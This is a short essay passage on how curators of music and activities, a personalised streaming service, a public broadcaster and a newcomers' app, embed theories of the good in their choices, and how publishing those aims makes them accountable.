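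Suppose 1,000 listeners hear ten songs each, and a tenth of all plays go to songs in Gaelic. A personalised service might play ten Gaelic songs to each of the 100 people who already like them and none to anyone else. A public broadcaster might play one to every listener. Gaelic musicians get 1,000 plays either way, but only the broadcaster gives the whole audience something to share. To prefer that result, the broadcaster must believe that people, or their society, gain from knowing one another's music. That belief is a substantive theory of the good, and listeners who never asked for a Gaelic song will hear one because of it.

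Such a broadcaster avoids some of the objections to curators with substantive theories of the good, because it publishes its aims, has to account for how well it meets them, and has rivals that listeners can turn to. But people who reject the aims may still have to pay for them, and governments can put pressure on an institution that depends on public money. The newcomer's app has no public mandate, but its owners could also publish their aims, perhaps by printing above the list, "Each week we include something active, something you can get better at and something run by a small group." Newcomers who disagreed with this idea of a good evening would at least know that the app was using it.
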